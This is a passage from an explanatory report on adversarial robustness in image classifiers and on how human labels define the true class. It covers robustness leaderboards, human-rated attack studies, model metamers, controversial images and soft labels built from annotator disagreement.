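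The numerical match is therefore probably mostly coincidence. On their own, the human labels are some evidence that a model that labels pictures as people do would score below 100%, and that evidence would be just as strong if the scaling laws had levelled off at 80% or 95%.

### Current scores and later checks

In April 2026, the 73.71% model was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at eight steps, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. The 75.28% that Bunzel reports for the most robust model is the AutoAttack score of *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that takes the same trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal features. An attack adapted to get around this suppression lowered the accuracy to 73.10%. MeanSparse is therefore second, because RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

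At least one published result, which is not on the leaderboard, is higher than either ranked figure. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images, using a different kind of network. With or without this result, the best scores have risen by little more than a point since 2024, less than the six points that removing invalid images would add.

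Little follow-up work has involved people. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two images attacked within the eight-step budget, along with a short list of classes. The audience mostly chose the model's wrong answers, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. The two images were selected and there was no control condition, so the demonstration illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its extent. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey at budgets of one to eight steps, but it asked people whether an image had been perturbed, not what it showed.

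Fort's note is mainly about a different failure to check the images. A rival team had reported breaking his defence almost completely. Their code started each new round of the attack from the already altered picture, so perturbations meant to stay within eight steps could grow to 160. At that size, looking at the pictures would have revealed the mistake, which the team acknowledged.

### A contest that starts with the judges

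*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), by a group mostly at Google, proposed a contest that did not take labels from source images or limit the size of perturbations. Attackers could submit any image that was unmistakably a bird or a bicycle. The defending model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. An attack succeeded if every human judge agreed on one class and the model confidently gave the other.

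At least three judges would see each image and say whether it contained a bird or a depiction of one, then answer the same question about bicycles. Answering "definitely yes" also meant predicting that "no other tasker will guess 'no'". An image passed only if all the judges answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object also had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. Toys and drawings were not allowed, but photorealistic renderings were.

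Under these rules, an ambiguous image can't count against a model because the judges throw it out. An image that has changed class counts under its new class. If someone altered a photograph of a bicycle until everybody saw a bird, the right answer would be "bird", and a model that confidently answered "bicycle" would lose. The contest therefore penalises invariance errors, which the standard test rewards.

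One confident mistake would break a defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. Brown and colleagues required 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary photographs to stop models from always abstaining. But a model could still abstain on every image an attacker sent, so a defender might win by detecting unusual pictures without getting any better at telling birds from bicycles.

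Google's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* project planned a contest, but the organisers wanted models to beat three fixed attacks first. The project page lists this warm-up as under way and the contest as still to come. One baseline network on the page scored 98.8% on its best test and 2.5% on its worst.

### SCOOTER and the question of whether anyone notices

Later attacks without a pixel budget recolour parts of a photograph or rebuild it with an image generator. Their inventors often say that people can't tell. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out a procedure for checking. They define a successful attack on an image $x$, which the model originally classified correctly, by three conditions on the altered image $x'$:

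$$h(x')=h(x)$$

$$f(x')\neq h(x')$$

$$\big|\bar r_{\text{altered}}-\bar r_{\text{real}}\big|\le \Delta$$

Here $h$ is the label people most often give an image, $\bar r$ is their average rating of how real the images look, and $\Delta$ is the largest gap allowed between the average ratings of altered and unaltered images. The three conditions are that people's most common label stays the same, the model disagrees with it, and altered images look about as real as unaltered ones. Many researchers would drop the third condition because some attackers, such as a copyright pirate who distorts a boxing match, don't care whether viewers notice.

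Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 50 real and 50 modified images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with six attention checks mixed in. Of 599 people invited, 346 gave usable answers, for a total of 34,600 ratings. The real images came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet photographs, and the attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

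Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to compare ratings of real and altered images, because a small study could miss a difference that people can see. An attack passes the test only if the data show that the average ratings differ by less than 0.2 points, and none of the six attacks came close.

| Attack | Method | Images that fooled the model | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
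|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour shift | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolouring | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Image generator | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Image generator | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Image generator | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

The attack that fooled the model most often was also the easiest for people to notice, and the least noticeable one rarely worked. The people had just practised spotting modified images, so an unsuspecting viewer would probably notice fewer of them. GPT-4o could rate the images for about $5, compared with £215 for people, but it labelled only 29% of the AdvPP images as modified.

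The ratings test only the third condition. Nobody asked the participants what the pictures showed, so the results don't show whether the original labels still fit the adversarial images. This matters most for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

The tests disagree most clearly about an image that really has changed class. Suppose an attack makes a horse look like a dog to everyone:

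| Test | Model answers "dog" | Model answers "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test with AutoAttack | Error | Correct |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' corrected score | Image removed | Correct, since nobody checks |
| The contest's rule, applied to horses and dogs | Correct | Mistake, if confident |
| SCOOTER's definition | Not a valid attack | Not a valid attack |

Only the contest's rule detects a model that ignores the change, but it is by far the slowest to apply. People had to judge every image, so Brown and colleagues planned to accept at most ten images a day from each team.

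## Do robust models classify images the way people do?

A robust model classifies a photograph the same way after someone alters it slightly. To classify images the way people do, a model would also have to match them on images that look nothing like photographs. Robust models resemble people more than ordinary models do in several respects. But they still classify many images differently from people, and robust models with higher robustness scores don't seem to match people more closely than those with lower scores.

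If $H(z)$ is the label that people give to an image $z$, the two targets are

$$\text{stability:}\quad f(x+\delta)=f(x)\ \text{ for photographs } x \text{ and all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,$$

$$\text{human alignment:}\quad f(z)=H(z)\ \text{ for any image } z.$$

A model that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable, though almost always wrong. Adversarial training avoids this by also requiring the correct label for images close to each training photograph, but it doesn't directly constrain how the model labels other images.

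### Sensitivity in networks and in neurons

Guo and colleagues compared units in artificial networks with neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex. They recorded from 21 sites. For a site or unit with response $r(x)$, they defined sensitivity as

$$\tilde s(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|r(x)-r(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the normal spread of its responses across unaltered photographs. Dividing by $\sigma$ puts neurons and artificial units on the same scale.

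Units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the neurons, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive. The neurons' measured sensitivity is a minimum, because the attack relied on an imperfect model of them. The researchers refitted that model over six days of recording, and at the smallest perturbation limit the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

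However, two systems can be similarly sensitive but to different changes, and a neuron's response isn't a classification. At an L2 budget of 10, altered photographs from a site's least preferred category made the site fire more than unaltered ones from its favourite category (310 spikes a second against 216). But the altered photographs usually didn't look like the favourite category.

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same image changes matter to robust networks and to the brain. They fitted an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 to neural recordings from two monkeys, and both networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. They then used each network to alter photographs in graded steps intended to raise or lower the firing at a recording site. The average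 correlation between intended and measured firing was 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one in the first monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the second. The difference is large, though these averages cover only five sites per monkey and one pair of networks.

Robust networks still predict the responses of these neurons only roughly. In separate experiments, Gaziv and colleagues found that their model ranked patterns of activity fairly well by how easy they would be to produce, but overestimated how strongly its perturbations would produce them.

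### Images that a model can't tell apart

Vision scientists call two different mixtures of coloured light metamers if they look identical to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues created the equivalent for networks. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activity at a chosen stage of the network nearly matched the activity that a particular photograph produced there. The network then gave both images the same label, although their pixels could be completely different.

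If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should still recognise the object. About 20 participants in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For ten networks without adversarial training, participants' accuracy fell as the researchers matched deeper stages, and it was close to chance at the last stages. Many of these images looked like noise.

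In most of them, the network confidently names an object where people see none. This fault is related to an invariance error but isn't strictly one, because the true label hasn't changed to another class.

Adversarial training made the metamers significantly easier to recognise in all five robust vision models that Feather and colleagues first tested, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Metamers from the late stages of the robust models were still harder to recognise than photographs.

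The amount of robustness mattered much less than whether a model had adversarial training. Across 26 vision models, robustness had a correlation of 0.73 with how easily people recognised the models' metamers, but this came mostly from the gap between models with and without adversarial training. In a separate comparison of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099), though a sample of that size could miss a modest link. In further support, two modified versions of another network, AlexNet, were about equally robust, yet people found the metamers of one much easier to recognise.

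When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. So much of what a network ignores seems peculiar to that network, and adversarial training removes some of these quirks. People might have individual quirks too, but nobody can compute a person's metamers to check. Feather and colleagues think quirks are avoidable because several changes to training and design reduced them. That is good evidence about networks, but it doesn't show that people have no quirks.

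### Making two models disagree

An attacker searching for an adversarial image must know the image's true label or assume that the label hasn't changed. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoided this by searching for images on which two models disagree. At least one model must be wrong about such an image, whatever its true label is, and people can judge the image after the search.

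For models A and B and classes $a$ and $b$, the search maximised

$$c(x)=\min\big\{p_A(a\mid x),\;1-p_A(b\mid x),\;p_B(b\mid x),\;1-p_B(a\mid x)\big\}$$

where $p_A(a\mid x)$ is the probability that model A gives to class $a$. The score is high only if A is confident that the image shows $a$ and not $b$, while B is confident of the opposite.

Participants rated how likely each of ten classes was to be present. They could give high ratings to several classes or reject them all, which most other experiments of this kind don't allow. Thirty people rated 820 images for the digit task, and two more groups of 30 each rated 480 images for CIFAR-10. Both sets included some ordinary test images.

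On CIFAR-10, a hybrid network trained both to classify images and to model what images in general look like predicted people's ratings best. Two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of the ordinary ones, and did about as well as the hybrid on the controversial images alone. But no model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the average rating of the other participants did.

For digits, the best predictor of people's judgments was analysis by synthesis, a method that learns what each digit looks like and picks the one that best explains the image. But on the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered, it matched people less often than an undefended network did. A model's rank therefore depends heavily on how researchers choose the images.

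The method is also limited when both models are poor guides to human vision. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte explains that one model may classify an image as a 3 and another as a 7 when it looks like nothing to people. Such images show that both models are wrong, but not where people would draw the line between a 3 and a 7.

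### Robust models against each other

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes a way to keep the images recognisable. The researchers used an image generator trained on ImageNet, which tends to produce object-like forms, and adjusted its inputs until two robust models confidently gave different answers. They did this for all six pairs of four models. For each pair, they assigned each model a different class from a list of eight, including lion, race car and container ship, and made three images for each of the 56 possible assignments. This gave $6\times 56\times 3=1{,}008$ images.

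Ten people judged each image, with no time limit. They chose between two models' labels and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. All four models matched individual people's choices about half the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time.

The 50% looks like a damning result, but the design guarantees it on average. If a share $p$ of the human answers match model A, the rest must match model B, so the average agreement is

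$$\frac{p+(1-p)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}.$$

Each of the four models was used to make the same number of images, so their four scores must also average 50%. Two models that matched people on 99% of all images would still average 50% on the images where they disagreed with each other.

An individual model could have scored much higher. When the researchers simulated participants who chose as one of the models did, with realistic variation between people, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%, and the other three would have had to average about 38%. From the real scores, we can therefore tell that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest, but not how close robust models are to people in general.

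The scores stayed near 50% for images on which all ten people agreed and for answers people were certain about, so human guessing doesn't explain the even split. But the same arithmetic limits what we can learn about the models from these scores.

A fairer test is to run models on images they weren't used to make. The researchers tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench on all 1,008 images, and each of the original four models on images made with the other three.

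| Predictor of a participant's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four original models | The 504 that each helped to make | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four models | The other 504 | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust models | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average (60.7–73.2%) |
| Another participant | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other nine participants | All 1,008 | 85.9% |

The 17 models agreed with a participant's labels 14 percentage points less often than another participant did, which is good evidence that robust models draw some category boundaries differently from people. If people were equally consistent on every image, a rough estimate is that a model with 67.3% agreement would choose the majority's label on 73% of the images.

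That isn't an estimate of how often robust models agree with people on ordinary pictures, because the researchers chose images that two robust models classified differently. The same images may be difficult for other models with similar designs. The participants also couldn't answer "neither". The comparison included no ordinary models, so it can't show whether adversarial training made the robust models classify images more like people do.

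Among the 17 models, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with size, accuracy on unaltered photographs or accuracy under attack, which ranged from 42% to 64%. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a weak correlation, but the result fits Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training helps, while further gains in robustness may not.

### The size of a network's categories

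A different approach looks at all the images that a network would confidently put in a class. Salvatore and colleagues call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\{x : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident that the image shows, say, a cat. They then estimate the number of independent directions in which the samples vary. One measure is the participation ratio,

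$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation along direction $j$. If all the variation lies along one direction, the ratio is 1. If it is spread equally over 100 directions, the ratio is 100.

The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a set of dimension $d$, the second distance is at least $m$ times the first with probability $m^{-d}$. On a line, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away half the time, but in ten dimensions only about one time in a thousand. The method needs enormous samples when $d$ is large, so the estimates for networks are lower bounds.

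The estimated dimension, measured by the participation ratio, is about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about ten for photographs of a class. The neighbour method gives at least 500 for the ordinary network, about 150 for the most robust network and just over 20 for photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains why attacks succeed. A set with more dimensions fills more of the space, so any image is likely to lie near it. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is at least about

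$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

The squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional sets to about 50 for full-dimensional ones, given CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and ellipsoids of a suitable size.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had categories that were lower-dimensional and further from random noise. The same trend appeared on ImageNet. In a few of the lowest-dimensional categories of the most robust networks, the samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer instead of noise.

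But the sampling method may produce part of this link. If a tiny change to random noise makes a network confident, the sample is still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A fragile network would then get a high dimension almost automatically. The correlation also doesn't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust.

### Are people really not fooled?

Salvatore and colleagues assume that "the perturbations that fool neural networks do *not* fool humans". This is reasonable for perturbations from ordinary networks, which rarely change how people label a picture when they have time to look. But in experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, larger perturbations from robust models changed most people's answers, so the assumption is wrong for those.

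The two findings are compatible if people's boundaries also lie close to photographs, but not as close as a network's. Changing a person's classification typically took about twice the perturbation needed to change a robust network's. Salvatore and colleagues tested robustness with the usual budget of eight steps, which may be too small to reach most human boundaries.

The claim that human categories have only about ten or twenty dimensions is harder to defend, because that figure comes from photographs, not from people's answers. People would also recognise a cat in a drawing, in a blurred picture or behind static, so photographs are a poor sample of everything people would call a cat.

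The ellipsoid formula shows how much this could matter. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise, a perturbation of L2 size 30 made people choose the intended animal 70% of the time. The squared distance is then at most 900, in a space of 150,528 dimensions. If human categories were ellipsoids of this kind, that would require

$$\frac{150{,}528-d}{6}\le 900,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge 145{,}128.$$

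People's categories would then fill almost as much of the space as an ordinary network's. This number shouldn't be taken literally, because real categories aren't ellipsoids, people had to choose one of nine animals, and some of the pictures weren't convincing. Even so, if people's answers in that experiment reflect what they saw, the ellipsoid argument and the low human dimension can't both be right. The correlation among networks doesn't depend on the premise about people.

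Differences in where the boundaries lie might also explain how a robust model can mislead people effectively but predict their answers poorly. Suppose an attack gradually turns a dog into a bird, and the model changes its answer at a perturbation size of 15 while people change theirs at 30. An attack of size 30 overshoots the model's boundary by enough to reach the human one, so both answers change. At size 20, the model classifies the image as a bird but people still see a dog. Controversial images come from the regions where two models' boundaries differ, so small differences in position matter much more for them.

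### What a human-aligned definition would measure

A human-aligned definition of robustness would measure how often the model gives the same answer as a person:

$$A_Q(f)=\Pr_{z\sim Q,\;i}\big[f(z)=h_i(z)\big]$$

$Q$ is the set of test images, and $h_i(z)$ is the answer of a randomly chosen person $i$, with the question, options and viewing time fixed in advance. The natural benchmark is how often two people agree. On the 1,008 controversial images, the 17 robust models averaged 67.3%, below the benchmark of 81.3%.

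The choice of $Q$ matters as much as the formula. Ordinary photographs are too easy and can make the wrong model look best. In Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a network without adversarial training best predicted people's ratings of ordinary photographs but did worse than the robust networks overall. A useful test therefore needs images found by searching for ones that models are likely to get wrong.

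A worst-case version could use the exact-in-the-ball definition with people as the oracle, but they would have to label every image that an attack might try. Controversial images require much less labelling because people judge only the finished ones, though even the 1,008 images required 10,080 judgements. But the guarantee is weaker, since two models may make the same mistake, which the search would then miss.

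It is unclear how best to train for this target. Golan and colleagues' results favour networks that also learn what images look like, but their hybrid was still far from matching people. In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, Tong and Jang (2026) propose training on the blur, noise and partly hidden objects that people see in everyday life, which might make networks more robust and more human-aligned. However, Feather and colleagues found that models that performed better on unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, did not have more recognisable metamers.

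A model that classified images the way people do would also make their mistakes. If it matched hurried viewers, it would call the altered spider photograph a snake. If it matched unhurried viewers, it would avoid that error but would still call an altered photograph of a dog a bird whenever it looked like one to them. That answer is wrong if the model's task is to identify the animal photographed.

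A model that accurately copied human vision would also help attackers. They can't compute gradients through a person's visual system, but they could use the model's gradients to design images that mislead people.

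## What is the true label when people disagree with one another?

The best label for a disputed image depends on why people dispute it. If one person clicked the wrong button, the others have the right label. If a blurry shape could be a cat or a dog, no single label describes what people see. If a photograph shows an ox in front of a barn, both "ox" and "barn" are correct. And if people disagree about what counts as harmful, someone has to decide whose judgment a model should follow.

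| Why people disagree | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Someone sees a ship and clicks "truck" | Check attention and ask again |
| Two possible readings | A blur that could be a cat or a dog | Record the share of people who gave each answer |
| Several objects | An ox in front of a barn | Accept every label that fits |
| Contested category | Whether a picture is harmful | Decide openly whose judgement counts |

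A majority vote treats all four cases as careless error.

### Careless answers and changes of mind

Experimenters usually catch careless participants with questions that have obvious answers. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had 2,571 people sort photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set into its ten classes. They showed an easy picture every 20 trials and dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. In a later online experiment with handwritten digits, 154 of 400 people failed a similar check, so carelessness can vary greatly between studies.

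Attentive people also contradict themselves. For *The Confusion is Real* (2026), researchers showed people some pictures twice, and 17% of the second answers differed from the first. For one photograph of a boy, which people labelled "boy", "girl" or "woman", 71% of participants changed their answer. Accidentally choosing the wrong label is unlikely to explain such a high rate.

Another way to find errors is to ask annotators for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained each label they gave, then judged whether the labels and explanations were valid. The study counted a label without a valid reason as an error, and treated disagreement between labels with valid reasons as real variation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets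 in which people compared AI answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Asking for reasons may work less well for pictures, because someone who sees a cat in a blurry image may not be able to say much about why.

### Soft labels

Peterson and colleagues kept all the answers instead of only the most common one. They collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 for each of the 10,000 photographs, and named the dataset CIFAR-10H. Most of the disagreement was in about 30% of the images. If $n_c$ of $n$ people choose class $c$ for an image $x$, the soft label gives that class the share

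$$h_c(x)=\frac{n_c}{n}$$

A classifier also gives each class a probability, $q_c(x)$. Researchers can train it to match people's shares by minimising

$$-\sum_c h_c(x)\log q_c(x)$$

An ordinary label assigns everything to one class, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that class a probability of 100%. If the label instead records a 60–40 split among people, the loss is lowest when the model gives the two classes 60% and 40%.

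Networks trained on these labels were slightly more accurate on new photographs, scoring 84.5% instead of 83.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and 51.4% instead of 49.4% on a set of less similar pictures. They were also much less confident when they were wrong.

Despite the paper's title, soft labels were a poor defence against attacks. At a budget of 4 steps, they improved accuracy under the fast gradient sign method for five of eight network designs. Under projected gradient descent, the loss rose more slowly with soft labels, but accuracy was only 1%, compared with 0% for networks trained on ordinary labels. The soft labels covered only unaltered photographs, so they gave the networks no information about what people see after a perturbation.

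Later results on accuracy are mixed. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, used 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs, chosen to include many that people disagreed on. With soft labels, accuracy stayed at about 78%, but the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's rose from 0.35 to 0.49. On ambiguous handwritten digits, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that soft labels raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 points beyond the gain from correcting the original labels.

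Singh and colleagues argue that when people disagree for good reasons, their shares are the correct target and not a noisy estimate of one true label. But a 60–40 split can arise in very different ways. Perhaps everyone wavers, and each person would say "cat" 60% of the time. Or perhaps six people in ten always see a cat and the other four always see a dog. Asking everyone again would reveal the difference. People who waver would repeat their first answer with probability

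$$0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$$

while people with settled views would always repeat it. The soft label is the same in both cases, although a model that is 60% confident resembles only the people who waver.

More evidence doesn't always reduce disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had the same annotators judge statements against a written description and against a photograph. Seeing the photograph reduced disagreement about some statements and increased it about others, with no clear decrease overall.

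### Images built to divide people

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether some disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. They generated handwritten digits that lie on the boundaries between models' classes. An image generator trained on real digits turned noise into a picture step by step, while classifiers steered it. They steered it either towards images that made one classifier equally confident in two digits, such as 3 and 7, or towards images that one classifier labelled 3 and another labelled 7, as in the controversial images of Golan and colleagues. Another model, trained on people's judgements, steered the generator away from pictures that people would not accept as digits.

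Four hundred people each labelled 500 images with no time limit. After the attention check, 246 people remained, with 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. People disagreed about more than half of the images and generally took longer to label those. More than 35% of the images designed to fall between the digits 1 and 7 divided people between those two answers, compared with fewer than 3% of those designed to fall between 7 and 8.

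These success rates are generous, because each image received only about six answers. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if the two intended digits together received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. With six answers, the less popular digit needs only one vote, which could be a mistake.

Still, models could learn where people would disagree. The researchers measured disagreement as the entropy of people's answers, which is zero when everyone agrees and rises as the answers spread out. They compared this with the entropy of a model's probabilities for the same image. For one network design, tuning on the group's answers raised the correlation between the two entropies from 0.08 to 0.74.

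Tuning on the group's answers also made models about 20 points more accurate at predicting people's answers. Further tuning on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person. This second step improved predictions for 241 of the 246 participants, mostly on the images that caused the most disagreement. On generated pictures of animals, group tuning added about 4 points and individual tuning added about 2.

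In the last experiment, Wei and colleagues tried to make specific pairs of people label the same image differently. Eighteen new participants labelled about 500 images each, and the team tuned a model to each person. The team then arranged the participants in 18 pairs and generated about 180 images per pair, steering one person's model towards one digit and the other's towards a different digit. An image counted as a success if the two people gave different answers and both answers were among the intended digits.

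The success rate for the personalised images was about 3 percentage points higher than for the first set, which nobody had designed for these pairs. Among the successes, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12 percentage points. If that share was 50% for the first set, as expected by chance, it was about 62% for the personalised images. The effect is modest, but some of the disagreement must come from stable differences in how people read digits, because random error can't be predicted person by person.

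### Several objects in one picture

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, typically the search term someone used to find it. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) includes a photograph labeled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. People who label this photograph differently may still agree on everything it shows.

Researchers began to correct this in earnest in 2020. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes annotators selecting every label that fitted each of 10,000 photographs, instead of confirming a proposed one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports a similar effort for all 50,000 test photographs.

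Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 photographs using seven trained annotators with suggestions from models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show none of the thousand classes. A third of the photographs needed more than one label, compared with earlier estimates of 11% to 21.6%.

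The estimates differ partly because they depend on how hard people look. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators for every visible object, but the annotators were zooming in on specks they could identify only from context. The team then limited the task to objects people notice straight away.

Accepting any label that fits helped some models much more than others. GPT-5.4's score rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91%. Robustness tests on ImageNet can also count a fitting label as wrong. If a photograph shows an ox and a barn, and an attack changes a model's answer from "ox" to "barn", the standard test records an error. The model is unstable, but its new answer still fits the photograph.

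Voting can't establish the true label when none of the voters know enough to identify the image. One ImageNet photograph of a snake was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a species that most people can't tell apart from a sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder". Finding out who took the picture was more useful than extra votes from non-experts would have been.

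### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree too, even about questions that have a factual answer. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read independently. They treated the majority's answer as correct and used it to score three other radiologists.

The model treats each expert's answer as the flip of a biased coin. If a share $p$ of experts gives the majority answer, another expert should give it with probability $p$, so the expected accuracy is $p$. When all five radiologists agreed, three additional radiologists matched them about 95% of the time. When the five split three to two, the additional radiologists matched the majority 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%.

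Random guessing would get 50% on those disputed X-rays, so scores on them barely distinguish an expert from a guesser. Disputed X-rays can also hide a model's weaknesses. At spotting medical devices on X-rays, radiologists scored more than 20 points higher than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 where all five experts agreed, but slightly lower where the five had split. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend a separate score for each level of agreement. They also cite work by Stutz and colleagues in dermatology, where ignoring disagreement made models look better than they were.

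When experts disagree, hospitals and dataset builders often ask another expert to break the tie. A different expert might have broken it the other way, so Elangovan and colleagues count the tie-breaker as one more opinion. Even a unanimous panel can miss a disease that a later test reveals. The test result then determines the true label of the X-ray, just as the animal that was photographed determines the true label of a photograph.

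Sometimes the picture isn't good enough for anyone to judge. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) draws on 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered the photographs good enough to judge in only 318 of them.

### Contested categories

No objective test can show whether a comment is toxic. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) object in *Jury Learning* that a majority vote always settles such questions in favour of the largest group. A soft label records the size of the minority, but not who they are or why they disagree.

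Their alternative lets the user choose the jury. A model first learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The user then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women drawn equally from four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who match that description, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. Juries chosen by 18 moderators of online communities changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

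This makes the choice of judges visible, but it doesn't show which jury is right, and a user could pick one that gives the answer they want. The jurors' votes are also only predictions of how people who never saw the comment would judge it.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar problem with pictures. The researchers recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge how harmful 1,000 computer-generated images were. Agreement was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect, partly because the researchers had favoured images that divided earlier raters. In ratings of the harm people personally perceived, Black participants tended to give higher scores than White participants, with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the probability was 0.55. These differences are small enough that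 knowing someone's group would help little in predicting their answer.

Professional training doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts who rated AI responses disagreed systematically because they worked from different clinical frameworks. People disagree less about the object classes in robustness tests, but those classes have unclear boundaries too. Volkov and colleagues added a special tag for toys and drawings because annotators kept asking whether a toy gun counts as a gun.

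### Ten people and a small change

Suppose ten people look at a blurry photo, and six say "cat" while four say "dog". After someone alters the photo slightly, four say "cat" and six say "dog". A model answers "cat" both times.

| Rule | Label before | Label after | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Cat | Dog | Right, then wrong |
| 70% agreement | None | None | Neither answer counts |
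| Soft label | 60% cat, 40% dog | 40% cat, 60% dog | 0.6 of a point, then 0.4 |
| Abstention | "Can't tell" | "Can't tell" | Wrong to answer both times |

Under majority vote, the model made an invariance error. The 70% rule removes both images from the test because neither answer has seven votes. A tester might instead keep the source label until 70% of people agree on a new one, and the model would then be right on both images. With soft labels, the model loses some credit for keeping its answer, but much less than under majority vote. If the right response to a divided panel is to abstain, the model was already too confident on the unaltered picture.

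Majority vote is the only one of these rules under which the alteration counts as a complete change of class, and ten people are too few to justify that conclusion. If the alteration had no effect and everyone was equally likely to say "cat" or "dog" each time, the majority would still change from one answer to the other in 28% of such experiments. More voters wouldn't solve this, because chance decides the majority whenever opinion is evenly divided.

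More voters would give a better estimate of the shares, however. If separate panels of $n$ people judge the two pictures, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{n}+\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{n}}$$

With ten people per panel, this is about 22 points, which is larger than the 20-point shift. With 51 people, as in CIFAR-10H, it is about 10 points.

### Scoring robustness against soft labels

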